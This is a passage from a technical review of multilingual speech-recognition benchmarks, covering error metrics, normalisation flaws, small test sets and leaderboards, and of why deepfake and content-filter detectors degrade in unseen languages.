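- **Decoder.** With the largest encoder and the same training data, mean CER in the languages with under 10 hours was 18.6% with the CTC decoder and 18.0% with the language-model decoder. In PazaBench the two had median CERs of 11% and 9%. These differences are tiny beside the gap between models that had African languages in their training data and models that did not.
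- **Pretraining and size.** Keren and colleagues attached identical CTC layers to several encoders and trained them on the same transcripts. Replacing an older encoder, pretrained on 128 languages, with an Omnilingual one of equal size lowered CER on the commissioned recordings from 30.3% to 26.4%. Enlarging the Omnilingual encoder about 20-fold lowered it further, to 20.8%.
- **Sampling.** Large languages dominate training if a model sees every recording equally often. When Keren and colleagues gave every collection, and every language within it, equal weight, CER in the lowest-resource group fell from 26.4% to 21.1%, and it also fell slightly in the other groups.

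The sampling result is especially informative because the architecture and the recordings stayed the same. A developer can lower errors in small languages by several points just by choosing which recordings to repeat. Two finished models might differ for that reason alone, and an outside tester would have no way to know that sampling was the cause.

There is also direct evidence that a related language can help. Muchai and colleagues trained one MMS adapter for Maasai from scratch and another starting from the adapter for Samburu, which Maasai speakers can largely understand. They did the same for Kalenjin, using the adapter for the closely related Sabaot. Starting from the related language's adapter lowered the character error rate (CER) by 6% to 20% in relative terms.

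It is hard to say whether some languages are inherently more difficult for a recogniser. Maasai and Kalenjin had the highest error rates in the six-language study, and Muchai and colleagues point to their tones, vowel harmony and long, complex words. But the Swahili recordings came from a different collection, and dialect or speaking style could account for some of the differences. A fair test would need the same kind of recordings, with the same number of speakers and hours, in many languages that differ in tone, vowel harmony and word complexity.

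### How transcripts go wrong

A high error rate can mean either that most words are misspelt but still readable, as in the German example, or that the transcript is unrelated to the recording.

Language and script confusion accounts for a substantial share of errors on some test sets. Keren and colleagues tested a version of Omnilingual ASR that works with or without a language code. Providing the code lowered CER on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%, removing about a third of the errors, but made no difference on MMS-lab or the audiobooks. They also found that CTC models, which don't accept a code, often output the wrong script, especially in low-resource languages.

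Other models also write in the wrong script. In early trials by Liang and colleagues, Whisper sometimes wrote Chinese, Japanese, Tibetan and Amharic in Latin letters. SraVaani sometimes misidentifies the language and switches to the wrong script. It also has trouble when speakers mix languages, as is common in India, because it writes the whole sentence in the script of whichever language it identifies as the main one.

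An unfamiliar accent can make a recogniser mistake one language for another, even when the language spoken has plenty of data. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) reports that recognisers often transcribe Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, as Malay or Tamil. Feng and colleagues add a small classifier that identifies the language from the encoder's output and passes the result to the decoder. They report 97–98% accuracy in identifying the language with little training data, in experiments covering five languages and 24 dialects. The transcript can still contain other errors. Attackers can also cause recognisers to confuse languages.

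A recogniser can also fail by looping, which means repeating the same phrase over and over. A language-model decoder relies partly on its own earlier output, so one repetition makes another more likely. A CTC decoder is less prone to looping because it can't output more characters than there are slices of sound. Muchai and colleagues cite earlier findings that Whisper loops and that it outputs made-up text when a recording contains no speech. They think this contributed to Whisper's high CER in the six-language study, but they did not measure how much.

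Error rates above 100% show some of the excess text, since only insertions can push a rate that high. Moonshine Tiny, a small English-only model, had a median CER of 163% in PazaBench. In a typical language, it therefore added at least 63 characters for every 100 in the correct transcript. The figure doesn't distinguish loops from other unwanted text.

Invented text is hardest to notice when it is fluent. Liang and colleagues give an example from Turkish, which had 4,333 hours of training data. The speaker said "Silahlar..." ("Weapons..."), and Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum" ("Peace be upon you"). The two begin with similar sounds, and the greeting is ordinary. Because the transcript contains no mention of weapons and no spelling mistake, a cascaded content filter would not detect the error.

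The recogniser's confidence, the probability it gives to the text it chooses, might help identify wrong transcripts. Liang and colleagues found that in languages with less training data, Whisper's confidence was generally lower and the correct word piece ranked lower among its candidates. An operator could send low-confidence transcripts to a human reviewer. But with one threshold for all languages, reviewers would probably receive a large share of the Basque or Estonian recordings and few of the German ones, and they would still not see mistakes made with high confidence.

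## What recognition benchmarks leave out

A published error rate applies only to one set of recordings and one set of scoring rules. A recogniser's character error rate can triple on other recordings in the same languages, and a badly chosen rule for cleaning up text before scoring can lower its word error rate by tens of points. In small languages, the test set is often only minutes long and comes from the same collection as the training speech, so the published rate poorly predicts how well the recogniser will work for new speakers.

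### The same languages in other recordings

Keren and colleagues tested how much a recogniser depends on the kind of recordings it was trained on. They trained copies of a CTC model with about a billion parameters, leaving out a different collection each time, and tested each copy on the collection left out. They also trained a copy only on MMS-lab, which consists largely of religious readings. MMS-lab includes every language in the three test collections, so no copy was tested on a language missing from its training data. The table shows the CERs.

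| Test collection | Trained on everything | Trained without the test collection | Trained on MMS-lab only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS (audiobooks) | 3.27% | 4.30% | 6.34% |
| FLEURS (sentences read aloud) | 11.95% | 20.95% | 35.72% |
| Common Voice (volunteers) | 19.57% | 33.46% | 43.35% |

Leaving FLEURS out of training raised the character error rate on FLEURS by 75%, and training on MMS-lab alone tripled it. Both collections are recordings of people reading aloud, so even a change from one kind of read speech to another raised the error rate. Some of the increase probably comes from training on fewer hours of speech, not just less varied speech.

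The difference is larger for spontaneous speech. Keren and colleagues trained their largest model with and without the speech collected for the project, most of which is spontaneous, and tested both versions on the new recordings. In the 13 languages that the older collections also covered, the character error rate (CER) was 39.46% without the new speech in training and 11.50% with it. In the languages that only the new recordings covered, the rates were 47.03% and 22.62%.

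The model trained without the new speech was therefore nearly as inaccurate in the 13 languages it had been trained on (39%) as in the languages it had not (47%). The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different languages and the first has only 13. Still, a developer could truthfully list a language as supported and report a CER of a few per cent on scripture readings, even if the model gets four in ten characters wrong in voice chat.

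### Test recordings from a familiar source

PazaBench shares all six of its sources with Omnilingual ASR's training data, in the proportions below.

| Source | Share of PazaBench recordings | In Omnilingual ASR's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 39% (version 23) | Version 22 |
| Naija Voices | 29% | Yes |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 12% | Yes |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | 11% | Yes |
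| FLEURS | 6% | Yes |
| ALFFA | 2% | Yes |

Identical clips are most likely in Naija Voices, which has no standard test set. The risk is smaller in Common Voice, but if Mozilla divided the clips differently in versions 22 and 23, some could have moved from the training set to the test set.

A model has an advantage on a familiar source even when it has never processed the test clips. The experiment with the missing collections gives a rough idea of how large that advantage is, since leaving out FLEURS or Common Voice raised the CER by 71–75%. If familiarity helped the best Omnilingual model by the same proportion in PazaBench, its median CER of 9% would be about 16% on unfamiliar recordings. It would still lead the models outside Meta's two families, but it would lose its lead over the better version of MMS unless MMS also benefited from familiar sources. The estimate is crude because it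 relies on results from a smaller model, tested mostly on other languages.

Benchmarks in large languages have some protection against this problem. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of recognisers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Each track uses several datasets, so a suspiciously good result on one stands out. Each track also includes at least one dataset that companies are less likely to have trained on, because its licence forbids commercial use.

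Small languages rarely have more than one speech dataset. VAANI is the only public test for 44 of the languages that SraVaani covers, and it also supplied training speech for SraVaani. Pulikodan and colleagues call for public test sets collected separately from training data.

Testing a recogniser on speakers from its training data is sometimes the right choice. In *Error Rate Is Not Enough*, Ibaraki and Chiang (2026) trained recognisers on four languages with between 48 minutes and five hours of speech each. They let the same speakers appear in training and test because a field linguist would use such a tool to transcribe the rest of a collection of recordings of the same people. A voice chat filter needs to be tested on new speakers because new people join the chat every day.

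### From characters to words

The best model in PazaBench has a median CER of 9% and a median WER of 34%. A simple calculation shows how so few wrong characters can spoil so many words. Suppose that each character is wrong with probability c, regardless of whether its neighbours are wrong. A word of L letters is correct only if all L letters are, so:

Share of wrong words = 1 − (1 − c)^L

With c = 0.09 and five-letter words, the predicted rate is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 0.38. The table compares this prediction with the rates Muchai and colleagues measured for four models.

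| Model | Median CER | Predicted WER, five-letter words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, largest, language-model decoder | 9% | 38% | 34% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest, CTC | 11% | 44% | 39% |
| Omnilingual ASR, smallest, CTC | 16% | 58% | 54% |
| MMS, 102-language version | 20% | 67% | 52% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, probably because errors cluster rather than occurring independently. The formula also ignores inserted letters and misplaced spaces. A model's median CER and median WER may also come from different languages.

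Longer words are more likely to contain an error. At the same 9% CER, the formula gives 61% wrong words for ten-letter words. To get nine out of ten five-letter words right, a recogniser would need a CER of about 2%, far below the 10% that Keren and colleagues treat as acceptable quality. An archivist searching old recordings might cope with a third of the words misspelt, but a filter that looks for particular words would miss many of them.

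The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Omnilingual ASR's version for new languages has a median CER of 10%, slightly higher than the leader's, but a lower median WER, at 32%, so it would come first if PazaBench ranked models by WER. WER hardly distinguishes poor models from one another. A Phi-4 variant has a CER of 46% and a WER of 96%, while a Whisper version has a CER of 74% and a WER of 97%. Muchai and colleagues conclude that multilingual tests should report both measures.

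Neither measure shows which sounds a recogniser gets wrong. Ibaraki and Chiang examined this by training a model on 99 minutes of speech in Kakabe, a language of Guinea whose transcripts mark tone. They trained it with and without SpecAugment, a standard technique that hides random parts of the signal during training so the model learns to cope without them. SpecAugment lowered the WER from 47.8% to 45.7% and also lowered the error rate for individual speech sounds, but the number of tone errors rose by 4%.

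That increase could be due to chance. In a second version, Ibaraki and Chiang added synthetic sentences, made by replacing words with others of the same grammatical type. Tone errors were then 11% higher than with no augmentation, although overall error rates were still lower. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 22%, and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of error types they examined. They suggest this happens because a model that loses the pitch has essentially no other cue to tone, and because tones are rare in the training data. Replacing words at random made rare words more common, and tone errors fell by 9% compared with SpecAugment alone. A linguist studying tone who chose a training method by WER alone might pick one that makes the tone marks less accurate.

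### Clean-up rules that delete vowels

Whisper writes punctuation and capitals, so OpenAI cleans up the transcripts before counting errors. The company wrote detailed rules for English. For most other languages, it used a basic rule that puts a space in place of punctuation and every character that Unicode classes as a "mark". Unicode is the standard that defines the characters computers use. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows that this rule damages text in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and other languages with related scripts.

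In these scripts, a vowel that follows a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to the consonant, and Unicode classes that sign as a mark. The rule therefore deletes the vowel and splits the word. Finnish words stay intact because the software first turns ä into a single letter, which is not a mark.

The Hindi sentence यह एक उदाहरण है (*yah ek udāharaṇ hai*, "this is an example") has four words. After the clean-up it becomes यह एक उद हरण ह, which has five pieces because removing the long *ā* splits the word for "example" in two. The table shows the WER if a recogniser makes either of two invented mistakes in that word.

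| Recogniser's version of उदाहरण | Mistake | WER before clean-up | WER after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| उदीहरण | Wrong vowel (*ī* for *ā*) | 1 of 4, or 25% | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| उदाहरन | Wrong consonant (*n* for *ṇ*) | 1 of 4, or 25% | 1 of 5, or 20% |

The wrong vowel is no longer counted as an error because the rule deletes vowels from both the transcript and the reference. The wrong consonant is still counted, but the number of errors is now divided by a larger number of "words".

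Manohar and colleagues measured the effect on FLEURS with a small version of Whisper and with copies trained further in each language. The table shows by how many percentage points the clean-up lowered the WER.

| Language | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

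Part of each reduction in WER is legitimate. In English and Finnish, legitimate clean-up lowered WER by three to five points, so most of the reduction in Tamil and Malayalam probably comes from broken words. The original model's WER in Malayalam could fall by more than 100 points because it was 287% before the clean-up. Malayalam words are also long and complex, so each one breaks into many pieces.

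Later developers adopted the same rule. Manohar and colleagues list Meta's MMS and Seamless models and a recogniser from AssemblyAI, and Hugging Face's software library also includes the rule. Two models scored without vowel signs on the same Tamil recordings are still roughly comparable, but their scores cannot be compared with those of a team that kept the signs. These scores also make Tamil look easier to recognise than it is.

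The Open ASR Leaderboard still follows Whisper's rules closely. In English it turns "zero" into "0", standardises spelling and removes "um" and "uh". Its multilingual track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, whose accented letters survive the clean-up as the Finnish ones do. But *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that this track and NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations use only basic rules outside English. If a German recogniser writes "20" and the reference has "zwanzig", basic rules don't convert one to the other, so the mismatch counts as an error.

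Some researchers write transcript clean-up rules for each language. In *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026), the rules for languages in Arabic script remove diacritics, which writers often omit, while those for Indian scripts remove only punctuation and digits. The paper also measures how often a model writes in the correct script, using the raw transcripts because clean-up can change the characters. Writing such rules requires someone who knows the language, and Manohar and colleagues recommend that native speakers and linguists write them together.

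#### When spelling is not settled

In languages without a standard spelling, a recogniser can lose marks for a transcript that a native speaker would accept. Keren and colleagues found that inconsistent spelling was one of the most frequent faults in the transcripts they commissioned. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so typists wrote the transcripts, or other people later typed up handwritten notes.

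If two competent writers spell 15% of words differently, even a recogniser that perfectly imitates one of them will have a WER of 15% against the other's transcript. A tester could collect transcripts from several writers and accept any of their spellings, but that multiplies the cost of transcription. Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge that SraVaani does not account for valid spelling variants, so some of the WERs of 50% and above in India's smaller languages may be too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

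Recordings can be labelled with the wrong language, so a benchmark could report an acceptable error rate for a language that its test recordings do not contain. Keren and colleagues asked proficient speakers to check samples of the commissioned recordings and transcripts in 206 languages, and found wrong language codes in 20 of them. The samples included at most five recordings and ten transcripts per language, too few to show how much of each collection was mislabelled.

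### Averages and small test sets

An average over languages depends on which languages it includes. Pulikodan and colleagues tested four systems on 32 Indian languages that only SraVaani supports. IndicConformer produced text in just 19 of them, so its average leaves out the other 13. The researchers mark that average as not comparable with the others. The last column below gives each system's average over the same 19 languages, calculated from their results.

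| System | Published mean WER | Languages in that mean | Mean WER over the same 19 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SraVaani 1.0 | 50.2% | 32 | 43.6% |
| IndicConformer | 53.5% | 19 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 32 | 57.4% |
| Saaras v3 | 73.6% | 32 | 56.7% |

IndicConformer's lead over Gemini 3 Flash shrinks from 14 points to 4. Gemini 3 Flash is about six points better than Saaras v3 when averaged over 32 languages, but slightly worse over 19. Both averages are correct, but a buyer who needs Bhojpuri or Mizo needs the result for that language.

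A developer who relies on averages can also choose a worse model. In Keren and colleagues' sampling experiment, giving every collection and language equal weight produced the lowest average CER across language groups, 10.8%, compared with 12.3% for the setting they chose. But MMS-lab dominates any such average because it covers more than 1,000 languages. Equal weighting raised the CER from 16.4% to 17.7% on Common Voice and from 25.4% to 27.6% on Babel, which has noisier recordings. Keren and colleagues accepted a higher average CER to get a model that handles more kinds of speech.

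#### How little 20 successes prove

Of the 32 languages in the SraVaani comparison, 23 have under 30 minutes of test audio. Keren and colleagues excluded languages with less than 30 minutes of validation speech when they compared languages grouped by training hours. The same cutoff, applied to SraVaani's test audio, would leave nine languages.

VAANI clips average about five seconds, so 30 minutes of audio holds roughly 350 clips and six minutes holds about 70. Pulikodan and colleagues left out 12 more languages with under six minutes each because a handful of clips could move the WER by tens of points. For example, if 70 clips contain 700 words and a model loops on one clip, repeating a phrase until it has added 200 words, the WER for the whole language rises by almost 29 points.

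Small samples are especially misleading when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a tester plays 20 recorded threats to a content filter, and the filter catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of 20 catches in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test cannot rule out at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

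A filter that misses about one threat in seven would therefore pass this test one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred clips from three speakers are not, because a filter that works on one person's accent will probably work on all 100 of that person's clips. The number of speakers can matter more than the number of clips, and speakers of a small language are harder to find.

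### What leaderboards reward

By 27 March 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard had ranked 86 models from 26 organisations. Two of its three tracks are in English, and the third covers five European languages. The main ranking uses the average word error rate (WER) on short English recordings, where only 0.6 percentage points separate the first model from the tenth.

Covering more languages does not raise a model's place in that ranking and may lower it. When NVIDIA's Parakeet went from one language to 25, its English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. When its Canary model went from four languages to 25, the WER rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. Srivastav and colleagues attribute both increases to the wider coverage, although two pairs of models are not much evidence. Omnilingual ASR ranks 53rd in English. It does better in the European track than several models that beat it in English, but the two tracks test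 only a small fraction of its 1,600 languages.

The table compares the English ranking with PazaBench for five models that appear in both.

| Model | Average WER in English | Median CER in 39 African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 63% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 72% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 6.02% | 85% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 81% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest (version 2 in English) | 8.14% | 9% |

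The last column shows that an English ranking is little help to someone choosing a model for Luganda. It is not a fair measure of these developers' engineering, because most of them never claimed to support African languages. The two benchmarks also differ on which models are English-only. Muchai and colleagues put the newer Parakeet in that group, while Srivastav and colleagues say it supports 25 languages.

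Keren and colleagues argue that leaderboards discourage work on small languages. Researchers measure progress by gains on well-known benchmarks, and better recognition of a language with few speakers rarely improves those scores, so the work looks less important and is harder to publish. The argument is plausible, but it is based on researchers' impressions, not a count of rejected papers or abandoned projects. NVIDIA added languages even though its English scores got worse, and Meta built Omnilingual ASR with no prospect of leading the English leaderboard. Leaderboards seem to matter most to teams that can't get noticed any other way.

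Later research can repeat a leaderboard's emphasis. *Position* (2026) argues that claims of state-of-the-art performance need better evidence, and it uses the Open ASR Leaderboard as one of its cases. It includes only the English tasks to keep the analysis simple.

Benchmarks are useful because only they let outsiders compare systems on equal terms. When companies advertise an error rate, they choose their own recordings and clean-up rules. Srivastav and colleagues instead run every model on the same recordings with the same published code, and they check contributors' results on their own machines before adding them. Keren and colleagues credit shared test sets with much of the progress in English since the 1990s.

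Shared recordings also helped researchers find most of the faults described above. They needed FLEURS and Common Voice to show that a model trained on religious readings does badly on other kinds of speech, and before PazaBench it was harder to see how often Whisper fails in African languages. A flawed test is more useful to a small language than no test, provided that whoever publishes the score also reports the number of speakers, the minutes of audio, the clean-up rules and the source of the recordings. A community that wants to test a recogniser itself could start with a few hundred clips of ordinary conversation from as many speakers as it can find, and keep them offline so that no developer trains on them.

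## Why a tool can fail in a language it was not built on

A safety tool that works well in its training languages can fail in a new one for several reasons. Its scores may shift, so the old threshold no longer suits them. It may have learned cues specific to certain languages or recordings, or it may depend on a recogniser that is weak in the new language. It may also work well, because speech synthesis could leave the same traces in every language. Theory alone is not enough to tell which will happen, but the explanations lead to different predictions that experiments can test.

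### When the threshold no longer fits

Suppose a detector gives each recording a score, and a higher score means the recording is more likely to be fake. Scores for real English speech are normally distributed with mean 0, and scores for fakes with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, at 2, the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of real speech and misses 2.3% of fakes, so its equal error rate (EER) is 2.3%.

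In one possible new language, every score falls by 1. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so the EER is still 2.3%, now at a threshold of 1. But the operator still uses a threshold of 2, so the detector misses 15.9% of fakes, about seven times as many as in English, and flags only 0.1% of real speech. The first row of the table below is English, and the others are possible new languages.

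| Scores | Mean, real | Mean, fake | EER | Fakes missed at threshold 2 | Real speech flagged at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Both lower | −1 | 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Both higher | 1 | 5 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Closer together | 1 | 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A published EER would not show the failures in the second and third rows. In the last row, the detector has become worse at separating real speech from fakes, and no threshold can bring both error rates below 15.9%.

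*When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) tests detectors on fake speech in 66 languages, but its collection has no human speech, as Zhou and Wang point out. A test that contains only fakes can't tell the second and last rows apart, because the detector misses 15.9% of fakes in both.

In Zhou and Wang's test, the scores shifted towards "fake" on the new recordings, so the old threshold rejected most genuine speech but accepted only 0.3% of fakes. Both collections of recordings were in English, so new recordings can shift the scores even when the language stays the same.

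If the scores have only shifted, the operator can find the new threshold from genuine speech in the new language, without making fakes. In the example, the new threshold is 1, the score that 2.3% of genuine recordings exceed. A few hundred genuine recordings from many speakers would give a rough estimate.

Adjusting the detector using unlabelled incoming recordings is riskier, because their average score depends partly on how many are fake. Suppose the operator shifts all the scores so that their average matches the English average of 2, which came from a test set that was half fakes. If half the incoming recordings are also fake, their average is 1, and adding 1 to every score is the right correction. If only a tenth are fake, their average is −0.6, so the operator adds 2.6 and the detector flags about 34% of real speech.

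Zhou and Wang found similar failures in practice. Standardising the scores by their overall mean and spread increased the share of genuine speech that was rejected from 78.7% to 89.9%. Another correction, which treated the top quarter of scores as genuine speech and the bottom quarter as fake, reduced that share to 47.3%. But on a collection in which 96% of recordings were fake, it made the detector accept every fake. Neither correction changed the EER, and Zhou and Wang prove that no adjustment can if it keeps the recordings in the same order.

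### What learning theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new kind of data. For a detector h trained on source language S and used in target language T, the limit is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the detector's error in the new language, and ε_S(h) is its error in the training language. Both are error rates at a fixed threshold, so the bound, unlike an EER, accounts for threshold shift.

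The divergence, d, measures how much the two languages differ for detectors of a given design. Two such detectors may disagree with each other more often in one language than in the other, and half of d is the largest such difference across all pairs of detectors. If one pair disagrees on 3% of English recordings and 40% of Hausa recordings, half of d is at least 37 percentage points.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates in the two languages for the single detector that does best across both. It is small if one rule works in both languages, and large if, for example, a very even rhythm is a sign of fake speech in one language but normal in the other.

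The proof is short. Let h* be that best joint detector.

1. In the new language, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the new language at most ½ d more often than in the training language.
3. In the training language, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the training error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*.

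The bound is an upper limit on error, so it allows for failure but does not predict it. The table applies the bound to the detector above, assuming that half the recordings are fake and that detectors can differ only in the threshold they apply to the same score. In the second case, real speech scores 1 lower than in English and fakes score 1 higher, so the two are easier to tell apart than in English.

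| New language | Training error | ½ divergence | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means 1 lower | 2.3% | 19.2% | 7.3% | 29% | 8.0% |
| Real 1 lower, fakes 1 higher | 2.3% | 38.3% | 2.4% | 43% | 0.1% |

The divergence is twice as large in the second case, but the error almost disappears. Divergence includes every difference the detector could respond to, even a helpful one.

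For real detectors, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues show that a tester can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. A neural network can easily tell English from Hausa, so half the divergence could be close to 100 points for a flexible detector, and the bound would then allow any error rate. The full theorem adds an allowance for error in estimating the divergence from a sample. For a simple linear classifier that uses 1,000 measurements of each recording, this allowance is about 68 points at 95% confidence, even with a million recordings in each language.

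A better training method cannot remove the problem entirely. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that, for methods trained on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, neither a small divergence between the two domains nor the existence of a classifier that works well on both is enough by itself to guarantee success. This is true even when an item's label does not depend on its domain, as in fake-voice detection, where a recording is synthetic or human whatever collection it belongs to.

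In one of their examples, the training items sit at odd multiples of a tiny distance along a line and are all labelled 0, while the target items sit at even multiples and are all labelled 1. A classifier that can only split the line at one point can hardly tell the two sets apart, but the rule it learns from the first set is wrong for nearly all of the second. Real speech is unlikely to be arranged this way, but a developer who wants a guarantee in Hausa still needs some Hausa recordings that are known to be real or fake.

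### Cues from the training languages

Languages differ in their words, their rhythm and intonation, and the order in which sounds can occur. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) argues that a model trained on one language is therefore likely to overfit to that language. The following examples, based on three features of speech, are conjectures about how this could happen.

- In Yoruba, pitch distinguishes one word from another. A detector that has learned how pitch moves in English sentences might treat Yoruba's frequent pitch changes as a synthesiser's mistakes. Mandarin training data might help, but Mandarin's tones are different.
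- Hausa distinguishes long vowels from short ones. If a detector has learned that synthetic voices hold a sound too steadily, it might flag a genuine long vowel.
- Zulu and Xhosa have click consonants, which are short, sharp bursts of sound. A detector built to find spliced recordings might mistake a click for a join.

All three would cause false alarms on real speech. The detector could also miss fakes, such as a synthetic Yoruba voice that uses the wrong tones. A Yoruba speaker would notice the mistake, but a detector can't learn the right tones from English training data.

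Published studies rarely identify the cue. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) tests detectors on recordings in which only part of the speech is fake, with artefacts controlled. All the detectors did considerably worse in seven unseen languages than in English, which fits this explanation but doesn't show which sounds caused the drop. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that phonetic differences may explain why its training methods helped less in Japanese, Italian and Korean than in Spanish and French. This is doubtful, because Italian and Spanish have similar sounds.

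### Language confused with tools, speakers and microphones

Recordings in two languages usually differ in more than language. The human speech may come from audiobooks in one language and from volunteers' phones in the other, and the fake speech may come from different tools. If a detector does worse in the second language, any of these differences could be the cause.

Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a detector on English and another on Chinese, then tested both on recordings from outside their own dataset. On ASVspoof 2019, which is in English, the Chinese-trained copy had an EER of 16.6% and the English-trained copy 30.7%. The Chinese-trained copy also did better on FakeOrReal, another English set. Huang and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods and recording conditions probably matter too, and that a fair test of the effect of language has to keep both constant.

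A change in synthesis method alone can greatly increase a detector's error rate. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on text-to-speech fakes, its EER was 0.4% on other text-to-speech fakes, 16.9% on voice conversion and 25.7% on speech from vocoders, the programs that turn sound features into a waveform. All the training and test data were in English and Chinese. A detector that seems to fail in Hausa could therefore be failing because the Hausa fakes came from a new tool, rather than because of the language.

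A speaker's voice can cause the same confusion. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained a model on English to identify the tool that had produced a fake recording. Its average accuracy was 99.7% on English and 60.5% across 38 other languages. But the training examples for four types of tool all used the voice of a single speaker, from the LJSpeech corpus. Without those four types, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39 percentage points to 11. The model had apparently learned to associate the tools with that voice.

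Removing the four types also removed four languages that had no other tools in the test, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of languages. The remaining drop varied from 3 points in Portuguese to 43 in Russian, where the model failed completely on one tool. Naming a tool is also a different task from telling real speech from fake. In a small real-or-fake experiment by Huang and colleagues, with ten synthetic voices in training, the EER was 0.06% for familiar speakers and 0.43% for new ones. Training on varied voices may be enough to stop a detector from relying on who is speaking.

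Confounding can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose that in every language the human speech comes from noisy phones and the fakes are clean audio straight from a synthesiser. A detector that labels any noisy recording as human will get excellent results in all of them, but it will accept a fake played over a noisy phone line, whether in English or Hausa.

### Dependence on a weak recogniser

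A cascaded content filter checks a recogniser's transcript, so it inherits the errors of a weak recogniser. Some defences against adversarial audio transcribe a recording before and after slight compression and treat a large difference between the transcripts as a sign of a possible attack. If the recogniser's predictions are uncertain in a language, compression may change its transcript of ordinary speech, and the defence would raise a false alarm.

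Fake-voice detectors built on a recogniser's encoder are less directly affected by its recognition errors, because they don't use its transcripts. Li, Chen and Wei (2024), in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection*, tested detectors built on Whisper. The largest detector, trained on English fakes, was more accurate in Swahili than in English, although Whisper recognises English far better. Detection is therefore not always worse where recognition is worse, though the result doesn't show that fakes are easier to detect in Swahili, because the fakes in the two languages may have come from different tools.

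### Why a detector might work anyway

Speech synthesis often has two stages. An acoustic model turns text into sound features, and a vocoder turns the features into a waveform. The acoustic model has to produce the sounds of a particular language, but the vocoder does much the same job in every language. If detectors rely mainly on traces left by the vocoder, a detector trained on English fakes should also catch Hausa fakes made with the same vocoder.

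Negroni and colleagues provide some support for this. Their model compares parts of a recording with stored training examples, so they could check which frequencies it used. For 38 of the 44 types of tool, the most important example centred on frequencies above 3,000 Hz, where earlier work had found most traces of synthesis. Pitch and much of what distinguishes vowels lie below that. But the model could locate frequencies only roughly, and consonants such as "s" also have a lot of energy in the upper range. Traditional telephone lines cut off most sound above about 3,400 Hz, so these traces may be missing from phone calls, where a bank most needs a detector.

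Li and colleagues go further and argue that the quality of the synthesis matters more than the language. They trained detectors only on English, and the best one did very well across a collection in 38 languages but much worse on speech from some of the most advanced synthesisers, most of it in English.

The encoder is another reason to expect transfer. A network pretrained on untranscribed speech in a hundred languages has already processed their tones, long vowels and clicks, so a detector built on it should be less likely to flag them as flaws. Huang and colleagues credit such pretraining for their detector's low error rates in languages absent from its training data. A good encoder reduces the divergence in the bound by representing different languages similarly. But pretraining trains an encoder to predict speech, not to preserve signs of fakery. If the encoder discards those signs along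 with the differences between languages, the detector will do worse in every language.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts what should happen when a tester changes one thing and keeps the rest constant.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | Reset the threshold using genuine speech in the new language | Error rates return to their old level; the EER was never worse |
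| Cues from the training languages | Change the language but keep the speakers, microphone and tool | EER rises, most of all in recordings with unfamiliar sounds |
| Confounding | Keep the language but change the speakers, microphone or tool | EER rises about as much as it did in the new language |
| Weak recogniser | Replace the machine transcript with a correct one | The tool works again |
| Language-independent artefacts | Use the same tool in many languages | EER stays about the same in all of them |
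| Multilingual encoder | Compare similar encoders pretrained on one language and on many | The multilingual encoder loses less in new languages |

Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, made one of the more direct tests of whether information about language gets in a detector's way. A separate program first describes the language of each recording as a list of numbers. Using only genuine speech in the training languages, the researchers learned to predict the encoder's output from those numbers. They then subtracted the prediction from the encoder's output for every recording, real or fake:

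x_new = x − gW

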